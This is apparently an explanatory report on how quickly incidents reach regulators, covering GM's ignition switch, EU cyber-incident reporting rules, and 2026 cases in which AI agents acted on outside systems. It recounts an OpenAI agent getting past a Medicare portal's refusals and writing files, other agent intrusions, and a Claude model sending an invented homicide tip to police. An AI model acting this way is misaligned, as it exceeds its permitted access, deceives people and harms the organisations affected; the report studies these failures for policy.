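Since 2003, car makers have had to send the regulator, NHTSA, quarterly data on claims of deaths and injuries, whether or not the company has found a defect. Center for Auto Safety (2014) counts 2,004 such claims that GM reported for the recalled models through 2013, and argues that the data had revealed deaths from the switch as early as 2004. The total covers claims from any cause, so it doesn't show how many involved the switch. NHTSA's staff considered investigating the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. GM had reported the claims directly to NHTSA, but the entries were too brief to show why the airbags hadn't opened, and the engineers who could have explained it worked for GM.

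### What GM changed

GM forced out 15 employees, including a vice-president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer, and disciplined five others. Mary Barra presented the inquiry's findings to staff on 5 June (Barra, 2014, *GM CEO Mary Barra's remarks to employees on Valukas Report findings*). By then, GM had appointed a vice-president for global vehicle safety with direct access to senior management, added 35 safety investigators, and started a "Speak Up for Safety" programme for employees to report hazards. It also moved recall decisions to the top of the company.

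GM's old process was slow mainly because nobody had to decide. Moving the decision upwards could have made GM slower, since a complaint now has to reach more senior people. But an executive responsible for safety can be asked why a file is still open, and an employee who can report directly to that office doesn't need each committee's agreement. Direct reporting gives a company something like the second route that Dutch laboratories provide for meningococcal disease.

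GM issued more than 80 recalls in 2014, far more than in a normal year. Some of these were a backlog, and GM was under intense pressure from Congress, prosecutors and the press, so the number doesn't show how the new process works in quieter times. But GM could not have first discovered so many defects in a single year, which suggests that many of the earlier delays came from its threshold for acting.

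## Cyber incidents in the European Union: who receives the first report

The European Union (EU) starts the reporting deadline earlier for cyberattacks than American law does for car defects. A company has to send a short notice within a day of becoming aware of a serious attack, often before it knows how the attackers got in, and it supplies the details later. Governments and companies disagree about who should receive that notice. A national office may know the victim and can help, while a central EU system could make it possible to detect that attacks in several countries are connected.

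### Three reports in about five weeks

NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity, requires organisations that many others depend on, such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers, to report significant incidents. According to a chart by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or damage to others.

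The reports go to the national computer security incident response team, a group of specialists who help victims of attacks, or to a national regulator. The directive, which Springlex (2022) reproduces, requires three of them:

- The early warning is due within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. It mainly has to state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
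- The incident notification is due within 72 hours of becoming aware. It gives a first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces that would help others recognise the same attack.
- The final report is due within a month of the notification. If the attack is still going on by then, the organisation sends a progress report and has a month after dealing with the attack to finish.

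The national body should in turn reply within 24 hours of receiving the early warning where possible, according to the copy of the directive on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman. The victim can ask for advice on containing the attack, so it benefits from reporting early. A car maker has less incentive to report a defect, because the main result is usually a recall. According to the directive's introductory notes, in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, reporting should not take staff away from handling the incident, which is a good reason to keep the first notice short.

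### What other countries hear

If a significant incident affects two or more countries, the national body must inform the other affected countries and ENISA "without undue delay", which sets no deadline in hours. For other incidents, ENISA's chart shows a slower route, in which each country sends ENISA a summary with anonymous totals every three months and ENISA reports its findings back every six months.

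If the same criminals attacked one water company in each of ten countries, each attack would look domestic to the national office, and ENISA might see only slightly higher totals at the end of the quarter. An attack on the first day of a quarter is counted about three months later, and the average delay is about six weeks, not including the time needed to prepare the summary. China's monthly disease totals had the same weakness before 2004.

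The national teams also exchange information directly through an EU network, so one of them may notice much sooner that incidents in different countries are linked. But the formal fast route depends on somebody recognising that an incident crosses borders, and the victim has to make the first guess within 24 hours, when it knows the least about the incident.

### A single platform for flaws in products

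The Cyber Resilience Act sets a different reporting route for manufacturers of hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe incidents that affect a product's security and "actively exploited vulnerabilities", which are product flaws that attackers are already using. Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027.

Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that a manufacturer files one report on a website run by ENISA and selects the national response team of the country where it mainly makes decisions about its products' security. That team and ENISA normally receive the report at the same moment. The national team then forwards it to the teams of the other countries where the product is on sale, of which there can be up to 26.

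The manufacturer must send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a flaw or severe incident, and a fuller one within 72 hours. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notice. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, so a flaw without a remedy has no deadline for its final report.

"Becoming aware" is a stricter standard here than GM's "determining" that it had a defect. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that European Commission guidance requires manufacturers to assess every tip immediately. The 24 hours start once this initial assessment shows with sufficient certainty that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, even if the company doesn't yet know the root cause or the extent of the damage.

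The Act limits how long a company may take to assess a warning, but not how long the warning may go unread, which leaves a gap at weekends. It doesn't require companies to staff a helpdesk then, and the count doesn't start while an out-of-hours message is unread. If a customer reports strange activity at 4.30 p.m. on a Friday, during business hours, a notice on Monday may already be late. If the same customer writes at 7 p.m., staff may not open the message until nine on Monday, 62 hours later. Even if they confirm the attack at once, a notice at nine on Tuesday would be on time, 86 hours after the warning arrived.

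### The power to hold a report back

A list of unfixed flaws that attackers can use is valuable to criminals and spies, so the Act lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it to other countries in exceptional circumstances. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, the Commission set out three grounds for delay in December 2025. The team may delay because of the nature of the information, because a receiving team can't guarantee to keep it secure, or because the platform itself has been compromised or is out of action. Prighter's *Obligations of economic operators*, which reproduces part of the Act, also mentions a delay when the team learned of the flaw through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder, the manufacturer and the team agree when to publish.

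A team that holds a report back must tell ENISA at once, giving its reasons and the date when it expects to share it. In especially sensitive cases, which the manufacturer has to mark as such, ENISA sees only partial information until the team releases the rest. If ENISA sees a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the team share the report but can't order it to. A single national office can therefore stop a warning, as CEWARN's officials could, although ENISA still learns that the warning exists.

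In October 2023, when the Act was still a draft, dozens of security specialists argued in an open letter that the reporting duty would give many government agencies a live database of unpatched flaws. They feared that attackers would target it and that intelligence services would misuse it. They proposed much stricter limits, under which companies would report a flaw only once a remedy was available, within 72 hours of its release.

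The risk of a leak depends on how many offices hold a report as well as on the security of the central database. As an illustration, if each office had an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in in a given year, the chance of a break-in at one or more of 28 offices (27 national teams and ENISA) would be 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%. Sharing a report with all of them makes a leak far more likely than sharing it with one team, wherever the database is located.

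But delay is also risky, because somebody is already using the flaw and a hospital in another country may be the next victim. An early warning can help even without a fix if users can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a device from the internet. If they can't, telling 26 more offices adds risk and prevents little harm. The power to delay case by case seems better than a fixed rule to share everything or the specialists' proposal to wait for a fix, provided that national teams rarely use it. Figures on how often they do would be useful.

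### The platform's first two months

ENISA's Single Reporting Platform was not yet live on 29 June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live*, and it opened on the day the reporting duty began. The first version is only in English, and companies have to type each report into a web form because their software can't send one automatically. Help Net Security reports that ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports later, including those about near misses.

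Choosing the right national team can be difficult, and a manufacturer that picks the wrong one may find that its report is invalid and have to file again. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) notes that neither the Commission nor ENISA had published a list of factors for deciding where a company "predominantly" takes its security decisions. The first 24 hours would be a bad time for a company with headquarters in one country and engineers in another to work this out. The platform could avoid the problem by accepting the report and redirecting it to the right team.

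Two months after the launch, ENISA doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many were late, or how often national teams have held one back, so there is no good basis yet for judging whether the platform has made warnings faster.

The national teams may also receive more reports than they can handle. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), on ENISA's assessment of EU cybersecurity, explains that advanced AI makes flaws easier to find. Reports are likely to arrive faster than many organisations can check them and fix the flaws, so checking may become the slowest step.

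### Evidence on speed

Germany's disease database shows how long each office held a report, but the EU seems to have nothing comparable for cyber incidents. CERT.at (2026), Austria's response team, has suggested statistics that would at least show whether countries apply the NIS2 reporting duty in the same way, such as reports per head, the split between sectors and the ratio of ordinary to significant incidents. A large difference between countries that late national legislation couldn't explain would prompt an investigation. These figures would reveal missing reports, but to measure delay, ENISA would also need to know when the affected organisation became aware of the incident and when each later step happened.

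The audits and assessments so far are critical but include few response times. Muncaster (2026), in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*, reports that in September 2026 the EU's Court of Auditors criticised the response to major incidents. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026) reports ENISA's finding that the EU still lacks a shared, complete and timely picture of a crisis. The national response teams scored an average of 54.76 out of 100 for maturity, with wide differences between countries. This weakens any reporting route that starts with a national team, because a manufacturer can't choose a better team than its own country's.

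Attacks on refrigeration systems on 1 and 2 November 2026 tested these arrangements. WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) reports that ENISA, the Commission, Europol's cybercrime centre and the networks of national response teams and crisis managers had issued a joint warning by 5 November, at most four days after the first attacks of that wave. National teams were already advising victims by then. It isn't clear whether formal reports, direct calls or news coverage alerted the EU bodies. Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea* reports that ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, later said the refrigeration attacks and recent AI models had exposed operational gaps and a need for timely sharing.

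The largest delay may come after the warning. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to install critical fixes on critical systems. Sending a first notice within 24 hours instead of 72 saves two days, about 2% of a three-month wait. Those two days matter much more to organisations that can act on the warning the same day, and to national teams trying to find other victims.

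### Several reports about one attack

If criminals tamper with the software updates of a company that makes connected medical pumps and steal patient records, the company may have to report to the national response team under NIS2, to the platform under the Cyber Resilience Act, and to the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Other laws cover critical infrastructure and electronic identity services, and the AI Act has its own incident reports. The table shows the deadlines under four of these laws.

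| Law and event | Who hears first | First notice | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, significant incident | National response team or regulator | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the fuller report |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaw | National response team and ENISA together | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | 14 days after a remedy is available |
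| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | National response team and ENISA together | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the fuller report |
| DORA, major incident | National financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing it as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the fuller report |
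| GDPR, breach of personal data | National data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | In stages, as facts emerge | No fixed date |

The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this adds to the stress of the first hours and days after an attack. The early notices are short, so a company with a prepared template can probably send them without delaying the technical work much. A small company without a legal department has a harder time because it must first find out which laws apply.

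### How DORA adds up small incidents

Financial firms report under DORA instead of NIS2, and DORA has a feature the other laws lack. Under the detailed rules that the Commission adopted in 2024, a firm must treat several minor incidents as one major incident if all of the following are true:

- At least two of them happened within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Taken together, they meet the criteria for a major incident.

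An incident is usually major if it affects a critical service and passes the thresholds for at least two criteria, which include the number of clients affected, the length of the outage and the cost. An outage of more than two hours in a critical service passes one threshold, and costs above €100,000 pass another. If a faulty update takes down a bank's payment service three times in four months, each time for 50 minutes and at a cost of €40,000, no single outage passes either threshold. Together the outages last 150 minutes and cost €120,000, so the bank has to report them.

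The rule makes a firm look for patterns that it would miss by assessing each incident separately. It might have helped with GM's ignition switch, where engineers kept classing the stalling as a minor inconvenience. But it works only if somebody has identified the shared cause. Firms have to check only once a month, so a pattern can go unnoticed for weeks before the four-hour deadline starts, and the smallest firms are exempt. The rule also combines incidents only within one firm. If the same supplier's software fails once at each of twenty banks, only a supervisor who receives reports from all of them could see the pattern, but no bank has to report if every failure is minor.

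### National teams or one central portal

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the separate reporting channels with one portal. This "single entry point" is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. ENISA would run the portal, and a company would file a single report to cover every law that applied. The NIS2 deadlines would stay the same. As Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains, the portal would check the format of a NIS2 report and forward it to the same national body that receives it today.

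Supporters want this to go further. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called for a single portal built on the Cyber Resilience Act's platform, with one template and matching deadlines. Companies operating in many countries would benefit most, since they would have only one form to learn before an attack. A shared format would also make reports from different countries easier to compare, as EudraVigilance already does for medicines.

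In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They make three main arguments. First, a report is also a request for help, and companies are more willing to ask a national team they trust. Second, most organisations work in only one country or a few, so a portal for multinationals would complicate reporting for everyone else. Third, a central store of sensitive reports from 27 countries would be an attractive target, and a failure of the portal could interrupt reporting everywhere.

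CENTR, which represents Europe's national internet domain registries, adds that under these laws even an international company typically answers only to the authorities of the country where it is established. If so, the portal would save such a company fewer reports than its supporters suggest, although the company would still have to report under several laws.

The argument about trust is fairly strong for a small company that has never dealt with ENISA, but it depends on how the portal works. If the portal forwards each report within seconds, the national team can call the victim as quickly as it does now. The security argument is weaker than it looks, because the same governments already send reports about unpatched flaws through a central platform. Still, reports of attacks on hospitals and power companies would add to what an intruder could find there. Deleting reports after forwarding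 them would reduce this risk, but the portal would lose the central overview that could connect the ten water companies.

The six governments called the promised simplification "unclear and unproven", and the Council's Presidency, which chairs the negotiations, acknowledged that the Omnibus had no impact assessment. But the opponents didn't show that national reporting is faster either. Their proposal to align definitions, deadlines and templates would help whichever reporting route the EU chooses.

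### Where the proposal stands

The Commission and ENISA held two technical workshops for national officials, the second with more than 150 participants, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The workshops did not persuade the opponents. Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that in June Cyprus, then holding the Presidency, offered a compromise that more than a dozen governments supported. Under the compromise, each country would set up its own entry point, and ENISA would run only an information website.

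The compromise leaves countries free to design their entry points as long as they try to make them compatible. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) shows that ENISA would also have to write open-source software that countries could use, an idea that came from Estonia. Governments would keep control of what information crosses a border and who can see it.

The Presidency's June text also extended the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches from 72 hours to 96 and limited the reporting duty to breaches that are likely to pose a high risk to people. This would mean less work for companies and fewer reports for regulators to read. But regulators would no longer receive reports of less serious breaches, which can show a pattern when many companies suffer them at once.

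Governments had hoped to agree by the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026, replacing the central entry point with national ones.

The European Parliament must still adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until they agree, a company hit by an attack has to follow the separate routes in the table. Under the Council's version, it would probably report through one national website and could look up its duties on ENISA's site, but a company with duties in several countries might still need several websites.

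## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI model that can act on its own to complete a task, for example by browsing the web and running commands. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, learned of the intrusion from an email almost three months later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the agency did. Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents, so OpenAI decided when to report and to whom.

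Most of the steps can be dated to the day and some to the minute. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age compiled a timeline from them.

### From the intrusion to the prime minister's office

| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
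|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | OpenAI's agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin testing whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw; the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, hears at 5:26 p.m.; the portal goes offline at 6 p.m. | 88 |
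| 17 September | The minister's senior advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June, including Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, which covers the government's first announcement. Both 18 and 19 June are correct, because the intrusion happened early in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

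It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office. Of these, 54 days (58.7%) passed before OpenAI recorded the event, another 29 (31.5%) before it told the agency, and the last 9 (9.8%) inside the Australian government. The first two periods are the detection time D and the reporting time R in the first section's sum. The split between them is slightly uncertain because OpenAI may have recorded the event a few days before 12 August. But together they took 83 days, so about 90% of the delay would have remained even if every Australian office had passed the warning on instantly.

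### Fifty-four days before OpenAI noticed

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time and found the record later, while reviewing what its security team called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

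OpenAI began that review because its agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. So 31 of the 54 days passed before OpenAI had a particular reason to search its old records, and the search took up to 23 days. Without the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI might have found the Medicare intrusion much later or not at all.

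A legal deadline for reporting would not have shortened this period, because such deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Monitoring the agents while they ran might have shortened it to hours. The records already existed, but no person or software was checking them for this kind of behaviour.

Services Australia could also have detected the intrusion. Albanese said the portal had clearly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Yet Services Australia began responding only after OpenAI's email. An alarm on its own server would have provided a second warning route that did not depend on OpenAI noticing the intrusion or being willing to report it.

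Some developers may be unable to search old records. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. But he could not say whether customers had used its models on such systems, because of a policy of "zero data retention", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports. The policy protects customers' privacy, but it means only the affected organisation or the customer is likely to notice an intrusion.

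### Twenty-nine days of checking

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation has some merit. A search through billions of runs presumably finds many events that look suspicious but turn out to be harmless, and reporting them all would create a lot of useless work for government offices.

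But the company could have written to Services Australia before it finished checking. Under a 15-day limit like the one for American drug companies, the agency would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under a 24-hour limit like the EU's for cyberattacks, it would have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier. The first notice could have been two or three sentences naming the portal, giving the date and describing the flaw.

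OpenAI also had a much more direct channel to the government than a public inbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, in early September, about a week before the government was formally informed, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident about three weeks before that meeting, but Altman may not have known about it. If he didn't, the warning was also moving slowly between tiers inside OpenAI, and if he did, the company chose not to raise it with Marles.

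Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged at the October hearing that the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The delay seems to have done little damage, since the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle individual claims. But the flaw stayed open for those 29 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it. A similar delay over a flaw in the claims system could have been far more harmful.

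### A public inbox and a weekend

OpenAI sent the warning to an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so they should have seen the email within 24 hours. It went unnoticed on Thursday, the day it arrived, and they opened it on Friday afternoon, 35 and a half hours after its arrival.

Staff began triaging the email but did not start testing until Monday. If they started at nine that morning, 67 hours had passed since they first saw the email. The agency took the portal offline 135 hours after the email arrived, and the wait in the inbox and the weekend made up about three quarters of that time. The technical work took two working days and a night.

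Services Australia's Cyber Security Operation Centre is staffed around the clock and could have worked on the warning sooner. Its analysts continued the investigation overnight from Monday to Tuesday. If the inbox had alerted the centre to a message from a major AI company, the centre could have started early on Thursday. At the same pace, it would probably have confirmed the flaw by Friday evening, four days earlier than it did.

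The wording of the email may have contributed to the slow start. OpenAI first described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, then explained that the model had used the flaw to read files. A public inbox probably receives many messages about supposed flaws, so it made sense for staff to check whether this one was real. But a company's admission that its own software got into a government server is much more likely to be true than an ordinary tip. OpenAI had also offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which could have settled the question over the phone.

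The government was slow to take up that offer. ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, the day after it heard about the incident and six days after the email. On 17 September it helped to schedule a call with the OpenAI security team in San Francisco that had investigated the agent's actions. The call was set for 22 September, 12 days after the team had offered to explain what it found, though Services Australia spoke to OpenAI several times in the meantime.

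The agency could also have taken the portal offline as a precaution on Friday afternoon, before confirming the tip. Researchers would have lost access to some statistics for a few days, and staff could have restored the site if the tip had been false. It makes little sense to wait for proof when a precaution disrupts so little and is so easy to reverse. Executives did not weigh the effects of taking the portal offline until Tuesday, after the testers had confirmed the flaw.

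### What the higher tiers could have added

The portal had been offline for two days when the minister's advisers were briefed and for four when the prime minister's office heard. Services Australia had the authority to shut down its own website, so it did not have to wait for anyone above it. Only about five and a half of the nine days within government therefore delayed the shutdown. Cutting the rest would have informed the prime minister sooner but would not have closed the flaw earlier.

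ASD probably could have helped if it had known sooner. It contacted OpenAI within a day of learning about the incident, whereas Services Australia spent its first days testing the flaw itself. If OpenAI had told both agencies at once, ASD could have been asking the company questions by Friday 11 September.

A national office could also have asked whether other agencies were affected. OpenAI's review had identified activity at three more organisations, each under a different government: Victoria's health department, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, and the federal Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Services Australia could examine only its own server, and its staff spent the week checking that the agent had done no more there than the email described. If OpenAI had sent the National Cyber Security Coordinator a single notice listing all four organisations, one office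 would have known about all of them.

The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier in the year, was among the last to hear. On Saturday 19 September somebody in Gallagher's office texted Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cybersecurity, asking whether he had involved the Institute. He replied that he had not, because the work so far had been on verifying the flaw, limiting the damage and searching for other traces. The minister's office suggested advising the Institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The Institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

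McDonald's priorities were reasonable for a cyber incident. But the exchange suggests that there was no established procedure for referring AI incidents to the government's AI specialists, and that the staffer was thinking at least partly about how the omission would look. Although the Institute could not have repaired the server, it might have known what to ask OpenAI about the agent, such as whether the same model had done similar things on other tasks.

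The prime minister's involvement mainly affected how OpenAI behaved. Albanese complained to Altman and criticised the company publicly on 24 September. Four days later, OpenAI published an apology and a much fuller account of what its models had done. It may have been preparing the account anyway, but pressure from a head of government is hard for a company to ignore, and a cybersecurity team can't apply it. If Albanese had known earlier, the details might have come out sooner.

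There was also a risk that the higher tiers would slow the release of information. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed a news report about six other incidents that OpenAI had disclosed. According to the report, OpenAI would publish incidents within 6 business days if they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. McDonald told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. The reason may have been partly security, since staff were still looking for flaws in related services. But the vulnerable portal had been offline for three days, so the government's wish to control the timing was probably also a reason.

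### The "low impact" label

Staff marked the incident "low" in impact when they escalated it on 15 September. McDonald briefed the minister's office two days later at a regular catch-up. A written submission to the minister on 18 September repeated the low impact rating and stated that the incident had no regulatory implications.

The label fairly described the data lost, and Albanese later called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. But the label was a poor guide to who should be told, because an AI system had broken into a government server without anyone telling it to, the first incident of its kind in Australia. Less than eight weeks after the submission found no regulatory implications, the government announced plans for a new regulator. As with the stalling cars at General Motors, an early classification affected how each later group treated the problem.

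A rule could avoid this by requiring certain kinds of events to be reported to the top regardless of harm, as the International Health Regulations do for smallpox. An AI agent getting past access controls could be on a similar list. There would be few such reports at first, but the number could grow quickly if many companies run agents.

### Credentials in the first email and the later statement

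In the email of 10 September, OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of that statement.

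OpenAI may have found the credentials after 10 September, as its review was still under way. Or they may have been in the program files and settings that the email already said the model had read, and nobody had looked closely enough. Either way, the first report was still inaccurate after 29 days of checking, which weakens the case for waiting.

When an outsider may have seen a password, the owner needs to change it quickly on every system where it works. An agency that reads "no evidence" of access to credentials has less reason to hurry. OpenAI may have corrected the point privately before 28 September, but this is unclear from the published record.

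The minister was also told, in a submission on 18 September, that there was no evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted credentials or data. This was more reassuring than OpenAI's email, which had described the model reading files and creating a small test file on the server. The minister's office was relying on a summary of a summary while the agency's staff were still going through the logs.

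When the government announced the incident, Marles described the agents' contact with the other three organisations as "entirely normal" and limited to public information. But OpenAI said four days later that its models had obtained configuration data and operational logs from the crime statistics bureau, and that it was uncertain how much of what they retrieved in Victoria should have been accessible. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, it said, the models had tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appeared to be public.

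Early reports are often wrong, and punishing every mistake in them would encourage companies to wait. A better reporting form could reduce the problem by asking the company to list separately what it has checked and found clean, what it has not yet checked, and what it has found. A company reporting "no evidence of access to credentials" would then have to show whether it had checked, and the agency would know whether to change its passwords.

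Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports, as Guardian Australia did in October, that OpenAI used AI to help write the email. The use of AI doesn't explain the error, because the staff who sent the email were responsible for its contents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told the October hearing that it now notifies affected parties immediately and updates them regularly. It is reviewing its agents' test activity back to November 2025 and will monitor new models more closely during training. It has also restricted its models' access to networks, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Closer monitoring addresses the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the access, and immediate notice addresses the 29 days after that.

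OpenAI also promised an Australian task force with independent experts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that it will focus on better notification and coordination with the government. OpenAI will also provide credits and technical help for Australian cyber defences. The task force could be useful, but OpenAI is setting it up and was itself late, so people who don't depend on the company will need to scrutinise the task force's proposals.

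In the week before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed another incident, involving the New South Wales national parks and wildlife service. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify any further parties "promptly and directly". By 10 October, OpenAI's notices had covered six Australian government sites. These disclosures are evidence that the review is finding incidents and that OpenAI is reporting them. To show that it is also reporting them faster, OpenAI would have to publish when it found each incident and when it told the organisation concerned.

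Kwon also said that OpenAI would support tighter regulation, including mandatory breach reporting. A company that already reports voluntarily has an interest in such a rule, because its competitors would then have to report too.

### Other AI incidents in 2026

The Medicare case was one of several in 2026 in which a developer's models acted on outside systems during testing or training. The table compares it with three others. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the dates for Anthropic's three breaches come from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report.

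| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic |
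| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | About August | By 9 October | Unclear | 9 October, from Anthropic |

Disclosure was by far the fastest in the Hugging Face case because the affected company published the news itself. It did so three days after the attack ended and four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. In the other cases, the public waited about two months or longer. The earliest of Anthropic's three breaches happened in April, so at least 91 days passed before the company disclosed it.

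In the fourth case, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a police web form during a test. According to Bot Mutiny, the city's police found it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to notice the tip and tell them. The false alarm came in through an ordinary tip line, so the police had to treat it like any other tip. The obvious way for them to learn that it was invented was a prompt correction from Anthropic.

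The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions another case in which Google's Gemini model got into multiple systems, but gives no dates.

Four incidents are too few for firm conclusions, and they exclude undiscovered intrusions. They suggest that detection by developers is a weak point. In three of the four cases the developer took weeks or months to detect the intrusion, while the organisation that noticed an attack itself published the news within days. Governments that want faster warnings may gain as much from better monitoring at the organisations agents are likely to reach as from rules for developers.

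### The government's review

In September the government commissioned a "rapid review" of how it handles such incidents. On 10 November it published the 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not release the findings or the full report. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with other agencies, including ASD and Services Australia. Involving the people who had handled the warning was sensible, but it meant that Services Australia helped to assess its own response. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell how critical the review was of the unread email or the weekend.

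Bot Mutiny quotes three recommendations that relate to reporting. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developers' intentions) as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who disclose them. This idea is based on Australia's existing "Limited Use" protection, which restricts what the government may do with information that a company gives its cyber agencies about an attack. Recommendation 8 is that officials consider criminal penalties, including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

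Some news coverage made the recommendations sound more definite than they were. HeadTopics, for example, said they included creating a criminal offence, but they only call for officials to consider options. EconoTimes points out that the review set no reporting rule or start date. The government's announcements went further than the recommendations. Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. He also said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would prescribe a proper way to notify the government. The reporting period is still undecided.

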